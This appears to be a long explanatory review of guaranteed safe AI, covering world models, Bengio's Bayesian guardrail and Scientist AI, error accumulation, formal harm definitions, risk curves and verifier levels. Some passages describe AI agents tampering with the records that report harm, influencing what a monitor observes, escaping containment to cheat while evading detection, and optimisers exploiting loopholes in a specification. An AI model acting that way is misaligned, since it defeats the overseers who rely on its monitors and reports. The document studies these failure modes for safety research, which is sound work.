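A wider set of pedestrian behaviors is more likely to include what the pedestrian actually does, but it also makes the car less useful. Even the widest of the three sets doesn't include someone on a fast electric scooter.

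Sets of possible outcomes are especially wasteful for modelling large groups. If a million households each draw either one kilowatt or nothing, and the model allows every household either choice, the grid must be ready for all of them at once, which takes 1,000 megawatts. If each household instead draws power with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, demand averages 300 megawatts with a standard deviation of less than half a megawatt, and 303 megawatts will almost always be enough. But households don't act independently when, for example, many people put the kettle on at half-time in a football final. A compromise is to let the shared probability vary between, say, 0.2 and 0.5, which requires a little over 500 megawatts.

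Ammann accepts this limit. The approach suits problems where the law of large numbers smooths out individual choices, and is less suited to problems that depend on what one person does. Ammann does not think it is promising for chatbots. One commenter on the essay asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested treating people as safe from any message shorter than *N* bits, but added that nobody knows a good value of *N*.

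### A bound for when nobody knows the right theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine how a learned distribution over theories could limit harm before anyone knows which theory is right. They study a guardrail that estimates the risk of each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

The argument starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a real danger, because the correct member may be outvoted. Adopting the most alarming forecast avoids this, because the correct forecast can't be more alarming than that. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail has to take plausibility into account. Otherwise one member with an implausible theory could block every action.

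Write *P*(*τ* | *D*) for the weight of theory *τ* after data *D*, and *h*(*τ*) for the probability of harm that *τ* gives for the proposed action. The first result uses the theory *τ′* with the largest product *P*(*τ′* | *D*) · *h*(*τ′*), which makes it both plausible and alarming. If *τ*\* is the true theory, then after enough data

*h*(*τ*\*) ≤ *h*(*τ′*)

The proof relies on the true theory, *τ*\*, having at least as much weight as any other after enough data. The theory *τ′* has the largest product of weight and *h*, so its product is at least that of *τ*\*. Since its weight is no larger than that of *τ*\*, its *h* must be at least as large.

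This result assumes that the true theory is on a countable list of distinct theories and has a prior weight above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. It gives no figure for how much data is enough.

An agent that learns while acting breaks the independence assumption, because what it has seen affects what it does next. Bengio and colleagues prove a second bound for this case. The value of 1 divided by the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, like the danger score in the reserve example, so it is unlikely ever to grow very large. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's weight never falls below *δ* times its prior weight *P*(*τ*\*).

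The guardrail can therefore drop theories with very little weight. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If *α* is smaller than *δ* · *P*(*τ*\*), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at all times and for all actions,

*h*(*τ*\*) ≤ the largest *h*(*τ*) among the theories kept

For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.001 under the first, 0.02 under the second and 0.6 under the third. The weighted average is about 0.009. With *α* = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and its estimate is 0.02. With *α* = 0.005, it also keeps the third, and the estimate rises to 0.6. An operator who rejects every action with an estimate above 0.05 would allow this one with the larger *α* and block it with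 the smaller.

The choice of *α* depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. One common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory took only 100 bits, it would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and the guardrail would need an *α* of about 10⁻³² for *δ* = 1%. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost any theory that the data had not clearly refuted.

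Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined each lever's average payout. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With *α* close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little. With *α* close to 1, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories.

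With 1,024 equally weighted patterns, the theorem gives no guarantee once *α* exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so it covers only the cautious end of this range. Even a guardrail given the true pattern often let the machine explode when set to allow a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

This approach needs data that carry information about harm, though no written definition of harm, and an agent might tamper with those data. One theory might describe when harm occurs, and another when the records show harm. While the recording works, both predict the same data, so more data cannot favour the first theory. If the recording fails, the data will favour the second. With a small enough *α*, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the recording fails. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could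 block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to compute the weights efficiently, how to limit excessive caution, and how to work with partial theories, since a full theory of the world would be too large to handle. Another is that the guardrail would rely on a learned estimate of risk, and an agent might find loopholes in that estimate.

### Scientist AI

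Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a 2025 proposal called Scientist AI. To build it, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the core of the design as a "Predictor", a powerful system that forecasts the consequences of actions but does not itself pursue outcomes. For instance, when an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor can estimate the probability that installing it will cause harm, and other controls can block the installation.

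Two features of the training should keep goals out of the Predictor. Developers present text in a form that separates a factual claim from the act of communicating it, so if someone writes that they want power, the Predictor should treat this as evidence about the writer, not as a drive to imitate. The training also does not depend on a prediction's effects on the world, so it should not teach the Predictor to steer events.

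*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that such training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded use carries more than a specified amount of residual harm. To let serious harm through, a Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are rare among the networks from which training might start, and no training signal directly rewards them. The proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

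In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* presented the result as LawZero's formal safety case for an AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. The result is a conditional theorem, and its conditions are claims about real neural networks that need separate evidence. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the honest AI as under construction. The theorem also addresses the danger of hidden goals, not that of an inaccurate world model. A Predictor without hidden goals can still lack data about a new virus, and then the most it can do is state its uncertainty honestly. The result also doesn't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent.

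### Models that agents verify as they learn

The methods so far mostly build a world model first and use it afterwards. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that keep learning and verifying their models as they act. The paper, published in a conference track for "blue sky ideas", mainly sets out a vision, but it cites some results from earlier research. Agents have learned simplified world models with a measurable error. There are formal languages for specifications that an agent can learn to satisfy from a manageable amount of data. Theorems now extend *safe policy improvement* to deep learning. In this method, an agent maintains a set of models that fit its data and changes its behaviour only if that would be an improvement under all of them.

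Current estimates of model error are conservative, and often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state. Delgrange describes a delivery robot in a warehouse that has trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier should treat the route as uncertified until the robot has better data. Existing theorems on safe improvement with deep learning do not yet come with practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

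Delgrange's main proposals have not yet been built. One is an error estimate that updates as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory. Another is a loop in which a language model writes a small program describing a new situation, a conventional model checker tests the program against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexample to revise it. The agent then acts, collects more data and repeats the process. Because the checker compares the program with the specification and not with the warehouse itself, only the new data can show that the program describes the warehouse incorrectly.

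### How errors add up

Even a model that is almost always right becomes unreliable over a long enough run. With a chance *ε* of a model error at each step, the bound of (1 − *ε*)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues shrinks as the number of steps grows. Let *ε* be one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

(1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

A controller that acts once a second takes 100,000 steps in about 28 hours and a million in less than 12 days. After a million steps, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance that the proved property still holds. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. Keeping the total allowance for model error below 0.0001, the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification, for a year of one-second steps would require an *ε* of about three in a trillion.

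Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter proofs are easier to find, but the errors still accumulate across runs. Together, a thousand runs of a thousand steps have the same 37% bound, unless engineers improve the model between runs.

Someone also has to justify the value of *ε*. By the same arithmetic as for the self-driving car, it would take about three million steps without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most one in a million, and the result holds only if conditions stay the same. Relying on a measured error rate therefore brings back the weakness of testing that the proof was supposed to avoid.

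The formula is also least informative about the most important errors. If a constant in the model is wrong, it is wrong at every step. An AI that searches for high-scoring plans also tends to find ones that look good only because the model is mistaken, so the error rate along its chosen path may be far above average.

### Is the world too complicated?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that adequate models of the most serious AI threats will not exist in the near term. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so eliminating software failures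 would still leave 80% of the risk. Despite large investments in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Biology looks even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating the body would also require data on its initial state, and when Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

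Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly which threats are worrying and why they would or would not materialise.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit beliefs are easier to challenge, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI could do harm by knowing about a single vulnerability,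 whereas a world model used to bound harm has to account for all of them. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

Ammann has a better answer to the points about simulation and measurement. Exact predictions require complete initial conditions, but a bound may need only a range for them. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This would be a sound overapproximation, though it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence system built on it is too hard for current capabilities. The example still undermines Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But the check covers only one route to harm, and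 a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could harm people without entering their cells this way.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro proposes a way to avoid the prediction problem. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine cannot make anything else. That is a much easier problem, but the machine also could not make any harmless sequence that the board has not yet approved.

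The objection about initial conditions therefore fails as a general argument, but the objection about complexity still holds wherever a sound model would have to be too broad to be useful. Ammann largely agrees about which areas those are, and recommends the approach for areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. One commenter on the essay thought even this was too hopeful, and called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be tight enough to matter. The commenter asked for a demonstration project, which would settle more than further argument.

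Dickson is less fair in claiming that advocates promise zero failures. Tegmark and Omohundro came close to promising that, but the 2024 definition allows for probability bounds. But Dickson's prediction that AI would speed up proofs and leave modelling as the bottleneck has held up well. The second *Safeguarded AI* thesis now says that trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and that people should audit these with particular care. It also suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy for consistency instead of correctness. Such checks could make the models much more useful, but a consistent model can still be false, so consistency alone cannot support a bound on real harm.

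### Two false assumptions

Dickson also asks how users would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer relies on cryptography and trustworthy hardware. But hardware can break the assumptions of a proof. Proofs about software normally assume that memory returns the values the program stored. In many memory chips, a program that repeatedly accesses one row of cells can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits it has no permission to change. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a retrospective on this attack, known as Rowhammer, to support their statement that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

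A successful attack of this kind violates an assumption about the physical world but does not refute the proof. The assumption is easy to overlook in a proof about code, yet even a proof that covers every possible input to a program depends on it. A runtime monitor could help by watching for unusually frequent access to the same row, and error-correcting memory can detect a few flipped bits. But an attacker who flips enough bits at once can get past the error correction, and the attack may also corrupt a monitor that uses the same memory.

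A more ordinary mistake could do as much damage. Suppose a company tests an AI system's hacking skills in what it believes is a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. An AI instructed to attack everything in the simulation might break into the computers of real organisations.

A safety proof based on the company's assumption would be worthless. In a world model with no connection to the outside, no attack can harm an outsider, so a verifier could certify every attack as zero-risk. The formula for accumulating errors would not help either, because this model is wrong from the first step.

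A monitor on the network could catch the mistake, perhaps before the tests begin. A small program inside the test environment could try to contact an outside address, and any reply would show that the isolation had failed. During the tests, traffic to unexpected addresses would also suggest a failure. The monitor would have to block this traffic as well as report it, because reporting a break-in doesn't undo it. A monitor that only checked whether the AI was following its instructions might miss the problem, since hacking is part of the exercise. A monitor that took its list of permitted addresses from the faulty configuration would miss it too.

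Monitoring is harder when an AI works against it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection. An AI that can influence what a monitor observes may be able to keep everything looking normal.

Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want developers to cut hacking-capable models off from the internet by default. This rule would restrict the AI's surroundings to fit the world model, so engineers would no longer have to model everything the AI could reach. It is also easier to check that a computer is physically disconnected than to check a software setting. Disconnection works for a test laboratory, but a controller for an electricity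 grid has to stay connected to the grid.

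## Can safety be written as a formal specification?

A guarantee needs a safety specification as well as a world model. Engineers routinely write specifications for systems with narrow jobs, such as requiring that a robot not hit anything or that a drone stay within a certain region. This becomes harder as the job gets wider. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to write it.

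| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A program that its developer trained only to win a game |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | People rate a chatbot's answers as acceptable or unacceptable |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | A language model applies the written rule "do not help anyone make weapons" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A moving car keeps at least a metre from every object |
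| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | "Never drive towards a child", where a network decides what counts as a child |
| 5 | Many parts that AI has written and people have audited | Hundreds of rules for an electricity grid, each reviewed by engineers |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of physical harm to people |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | None exists |

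Specifications rank higher for covering more harms as well as for being more rigorous. A Level 3 rule about distance is easier to trust than hundreds of rules drafted by AI, but it leaves out most harms. The agenda doesn't depend on reaching Level 7, because a guarantee only has to exclude certain harms, not describe a good world. A general-purpose assistant may still need a broad definition of harm, which is far beyond Level 3.

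### A target that can be fully met

Much research on AI safety describes good behaviour with a *reward function*, which scores what a system does. A specification can express things that reward functions usually cannot. It can compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, as Dalrymple's sample limit on harm does. It can also relate several runs of a system, for instance by requiring a program's public output to stay the same when only its secret data changes.

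A specification must also be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it collects always has a reason to collect more, even by making more dust. If its goal is instead to leave less than a gram on the floor, it can finish. Dalrymple and colleagues impose this requirement to "relieve optimisation pressure".

A robot that maximises the probability of a clean floor can always gain a little by checking again, or by locking people out of the room, even though no probability can exceed 1. A bound alone therefore doesn't remove the pressure to keep optimising. That pressure stops only at a threshold, such as a probability of 0.999, above which further improvement adds nothing to the robot's score. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI provides such a threshold.

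Optimisation pressure matters because of *Goodhart's law*, the informal principle that a good measure tends to stop being one when people make it their target. Harm is hard to define, so specification writers often use a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can match people's judgements well in normal situations and still fail reliably once a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be highly accurate, so they evidently don't expect thresholds to solve the problem.

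A simple case shows why thresholds are not enough. Suppose a landlord installs an AI heating controller in an elderly tenant's flat. The specification requires the thermostat's sensor to read at least 18 degrees all night with a probability of at least 0.9999, and the landlord wants the lowest bill that meets it. Of 1,000 designs that meet the specification, 999 heat the whole flat for £3 to £5 a night. The other blows a little warm air at the sensor, costs 20 pence a night and leaves the bedroom at 9 degrees. An engineer who picked a design at random would endanger the tenant one time in 1,000, but software that picks the cheapest would do so every time, with a valid proof that its choice meets the specification.

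The threshold removed any reason to push the sensor reading higher, but there was still pressure to save money, and the cheapest way to do that was to exploit the difference between the sensor and the room. The landlord could also set a threshold for cost, by accepting any design below £5 and choosing at random. That would bring the danger back to one in 1,000 but raise the bill. Alternatively, the specification could refer to the air around the tenant instead of the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to mention quantities that nobody observes directly, but the world model must then include them, so someone would have to model how warm air moves through the flat.

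In the gatekeeper workflow, developers train a controller until the verifier accepts it. This training can also favor controllers that pass by exploiting loopholes in the specification.

### From DNA synthesisers to chatbots

The easiest specifications concern what a machine itself does. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. These specifications need little or no model of the outside world.

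For the synthesiser, the proof has to show that the machine refuses every sequence on a list. A customer could try to get around the list by changing a letter. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants with one change and about 179,000 with two, so the list can cover close copies, but it cannot cover an unfamiliar sequence that has the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious version, in which the machine refuses anything that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxic substance and accepts sequences that could benefit people. That specification depends on how molecular structure causes disease. The specification for the same machine can therefore be very easy or very hard to write, depending on how much protection people want.

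A self-driving car falls in between. No car can keep a minimum distance if another driver swerves into its path, and sometimes a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a lane line it should stay behind. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of formal rules in which some take priority over others. The rules still concern positions and speeds, which engineers can measure.

A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A common painkiller helps most people with a headache but can cause bleeding in someone with a stomach ulcer. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Rules that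 an AI must never lie, or must always follow human instructions, raise the same difficulties.

### Defining harm

Philosophers disagree on how to define harm, and one, Ben Bradley, called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. On the simplest account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Dalrymple's sample limit uses this comparison, with a run in which the AI does nothing as the baseline.

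The comparison gives a doubtful result when two threats coincide. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. If it had done nothing, the rebels would have killed them. Every victim is harmed in both runs, so under the sample limit the drone has added no harm.

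Beckers and colleagues avoid this verdict with a finer notion of causation. They describe a situation with variables and equations for how the variables affect one another. To test whether an action caused an outcome, they change the action in the model and recalculate the outcome, but they may hold some other variables at their actual values. In the drone's case, one such variable is whether the rebels killed the refugees, which they did not do because the refugees were already dead. If the model keeps that fact fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

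An action then harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person's outcome is worse than a *default*, a level of well-being that serves as the normal case.
- The action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harming people from merely failing to help them. If a customer leaves no tip, a waiter in the United States ends up below the default because tipping is normal there, but a waiter in a country without tipping does not. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. The flexibility is also a danger for a safety guarantee, because a developer can set the default so low that no outcome counts as harm.

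Judgments of harm also depend on which alternative actions the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob, less severely than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. Beckers and colleagues call harm *strict* only if the alternative action would not have led to something worse. The manufacturer gave the car two options, to hit the fence or to do nothing, so the harm is not strict. Bob replies that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that third option, the harm is strict.

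*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) stays closer to the do-nothing comparison, measuring harm by how much better off a person would have been under a default *action*, such as no treatment. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so treatment 2 harms 10% of its patients.

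A clinical trial cannot show this difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Given only the death rates, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 20% for either treatment. Only a causal model of how the treatments work can narrow the range, and without one a cautious verifier would have to assume 20%. A specification of this kind therefore relies heavily on the world model, even when there is plenty of outcome data.

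Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, the default action can never do harm. If following clinical guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction counts as harming nobody. The same problem would arise if engineers compared a grid controller with the present human operators. A controller that copied the operators exactly would cause no harm by definition, however many people the operators injure. Richens and colleagues also have a more general definition, which handles cases like the drone by comparing outcomes along selected causal paths. But Beckers and colleagues point out that it leaves the modeller free to choose the paths.

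Neither definition is ready for a large world model. Under the definition that uses a default level of well-being, deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because they have small models in mind, but a model of a national grid would be large. In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, present a simplified form of the definition as an appealing starting point, but admit that using it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

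### Ways to narrow the task

Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult definition by specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, nobody can state formally what it means for a car's vision software to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every possible image, but it is much easier to state that the car must not hit anyone. The proof becomes harder, however, because verifiers normally break a large proof into smaller ones about the components, and here an important component has no specification. They must either infer what the rest of the car needs from the vision software, or show that the car stays safe despite the software's mistakes.

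Another approach is to use a condition that is stricter than necessary. For example, researchers have proposed designs in which an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, or even to find out about it. If the condition guarantees safety, nobody has to define harm precisely. But it also makes the system less useful, since a grid controller has to influence the grid. A medical chatbot that never mentions drugs cannot recommend a dangerous one, but it also cannot tell a patient to keep taking insulin. Leaving out necessary advice can itself do harm, so even a very restrictive rule may not guarantee safety.

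The Level 4 approach leaves difficult concepts to neural networks and keeps the logic around them formal. *Agents as Software* (2026) includes such concepts in its plan for specifying the behaviour of AI agents, and expresses some of them in ordinary language. If the concept is "child", for example, the proof covers whatever the network labels as a child, which may differ from what people would call a child. Suppose a verifier shows that a car endangers a labelled child on at most one trip in 10,000, but on one trip in 1,000 the network fails to recognise a child who is there. The bound for real children is then 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 per trip, 11 times as high. Testing is the only obvious way to measure the network's error rate. And if the car's planner searches for fast routes that count as safe, it may favour situations in which the network misses a child.

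Learning the entire specification from human behaviour would go further, but the data usually fit several explanations. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or be afraid of lifts, and watching them climb more stairs will not show which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this ambiguity often remains even with infinite data, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people choose. One alternative is to treat the interaction as a cooperative game in which the human and the AI share a goal that only the human knows, so the AI has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. The AI still has to infer the goal from what the human does, so many of the same problems return.

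### From intentions to formal statements

AI systems can also help people write specifications. Software engineers have the most experience with this, because they increasingly rely on AI-written code that nobody reads. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that translating what users want into checkable specifications is now the key challenge for reliable software. For example, a program asked to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. A formal specification determines which result is correct, but only the user knows whether that is the result they wanted.

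An AI-written specification can also be so weak that a useless program satisfies it. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct answer, [2, 3], but also [2], [3] and an empty list. A program that always returns an empty list could therefore pass verification. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

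An automated test found this mistake by taking an input with its correct output, altering the output, and checking whether the specification rejected the altered version. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. Safety specifications need a slightly different version of this test. Their purpose is to prevent harm, so it is often fine if a system that does nothing satisfies them. The serious mistake is to accept a harmful outcome. Reviewers could invent many harmful outcomes and check that the specification rejects each one, but they would only find the kinds of gaps they had thought of.

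The available measurements come mostly from small benchmark problems. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automated tool had missed. Lahiri reports no general rate at which AI-written specifications are wrong or empty. The models in these studies are several generations old, and GPT-4 did substantially better than its predecessor, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. Even with better models, the user's judgement is still necessary because the request itself can be ambiguous.

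A tool called TiCoder makes that judgement easier. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for safety, with AI systems that generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. If every candidate omits the same harm, they won't differ on it, so the user won't be asked about it.

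The largest success in Lahiri's survey is a system that turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, which a compiler then used to produce provably correct software. Engineers had already debated and published those standards. Nobody has written a comparable document about acceptable harm from a grid controller, so the people affected would have to work out what they want before anyone could formalise it.

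### Who sets the permitted risk

Even a perfect definition of harm leaves open how much risk to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest expressing society's criteria as a *societal risk curve*, a tool from nuclear safety and aviation. For every number *N*, the curve gives the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Unlike the sample limit on harm, it distinguishes between one victim and a million. If the limit is 0.001/*N* per year, the system may cause a fatal accident at most once in 1,000 years on average, and an accident with 100 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years. A society that especially fears large disasters could choose 0.001/*N*² instead, which would lower the second limit to once in 10 million years.

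These limits become extremely low for the catastrophes that motivate the agenda. Even the more lenient curve would limit the probability of an accident that kills all 8 billion people to about one in 8 trillion per year. No verifier could justify a bound that low when the chance that the world model is wrong is far higher.

In October 2024, Dalrymple's ARIA programme called for proposals, offering £3.4 million for research on topics such as eliciting these curves from the public, ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications, and mathematical methods for reaching a compromise when the groups' goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. ARIA chose six teams from fields including economics, law and practical philosophy. Ammann wrote the second version of Dalrymple's thesis, which keeps this work and adds that methods for combining preferences should cope with partial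 information about what people want.

The method used to combine people's preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves. Suppose three groups would accept annual risks of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million from the same system. The average of these limits is about one in 2,700, the median is one in 10,000, and a veto for the most cautious group would set the limit at one in a million. We can calculate what each method implies, but people still have to decide which is fair.

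Politicians have begun to claim that decision. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first being that it doesn't define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. ARIA's call concentrated instead on deliberation among stakeholders, which a government could use to inform its decision.

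Official thresholds would help the agenda considerably, because a verifier needs a number to check against, and developers who choose their own have an incentive to make it lenient. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. A British limit would apply, at most, to what those companies offer in Britain.

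### Obedience to a bad specification

Verification works just as well on a harmful specification as on a good one. Tools that can prove a drone will stay out of civilian airspace could also help prove that it will attack everyone on a list, which would make it a more dependable weapon. The definition of guaranteed safe AI excludes such a drone because it requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, but a proof checker cannot enforce that requirement.

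Provable obedience could also remove an existing safeguard. Armies and police forces depend on many people, some of whom will refuse a criminal order or reveal it. AI systems that provably carry out their specification would do neither unless the specification required it. Ammann's thesis raises a related concern, that institutions might adopt the new technology and lose the channels through which people now keep them roughly in line with human interests. The thesis treats how to prevent this as an open problem.

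Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise the opposite possibility, that formal specifications will make democratic oversight easier. Outsiders can read a specification and object to it, which is hardly possible with the billions of numbers in a neural network. But this helps only if the system's owner must publish the specification. Ammann's programme is also interested in certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. These could protect patients' records or trade secrets, but if they also concealed the specification, the public could confirm that the system obeys its rules but not find out what the rules are.

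Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that would run only software with an approved proof. This could stop criminals from using their own specifications, but it would also give whoever approves the specifications control over what every such machine may do. If the approvers were corrupt, the hardware would prevent anyone from running software to resist them.

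## Can the behaviour of powerful AI be proved to stay within bounds?

Once people have agreed on a world model and a specification, a verifier has to establish that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels by the strength of the assurance they give.

| Level | Method | What people know when it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing they can put a number on |
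| 1 | Improvised tests | How the system did on a few cases |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | How it compares with other systems |
| 3 | Test templates that software fills in at random | How it does on a wider range of cases |
| 4 | *Black-box fuzzing*, in which a program uses the system's answers to invent harder inputs | Which failures an automated attacker found |
| 5 | *White-box fuzzing*, which also uses the system's internal states | The same, with attacks that reach more of the system |
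| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate of unknown accuracy |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined, starting where failures seem likeliest | The same, though failures should appear sooner |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains unchecked | The size of the gap |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | A ceiling on the risk, which may be zero |
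| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The ceiling and the reason for it |

Dalrymple and colleagues require Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The methods on Levels 1 to 7 can all find failures, but when they find none, they do not quantify the remaining danger unless someone assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests.

Level 6 is weaker than it sounds. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments. A billion tests a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. The output at Level 8 would at least show that this is almost none of the possible prompts. To do better, a verifier has to use the system's structure to check many inputs at once.

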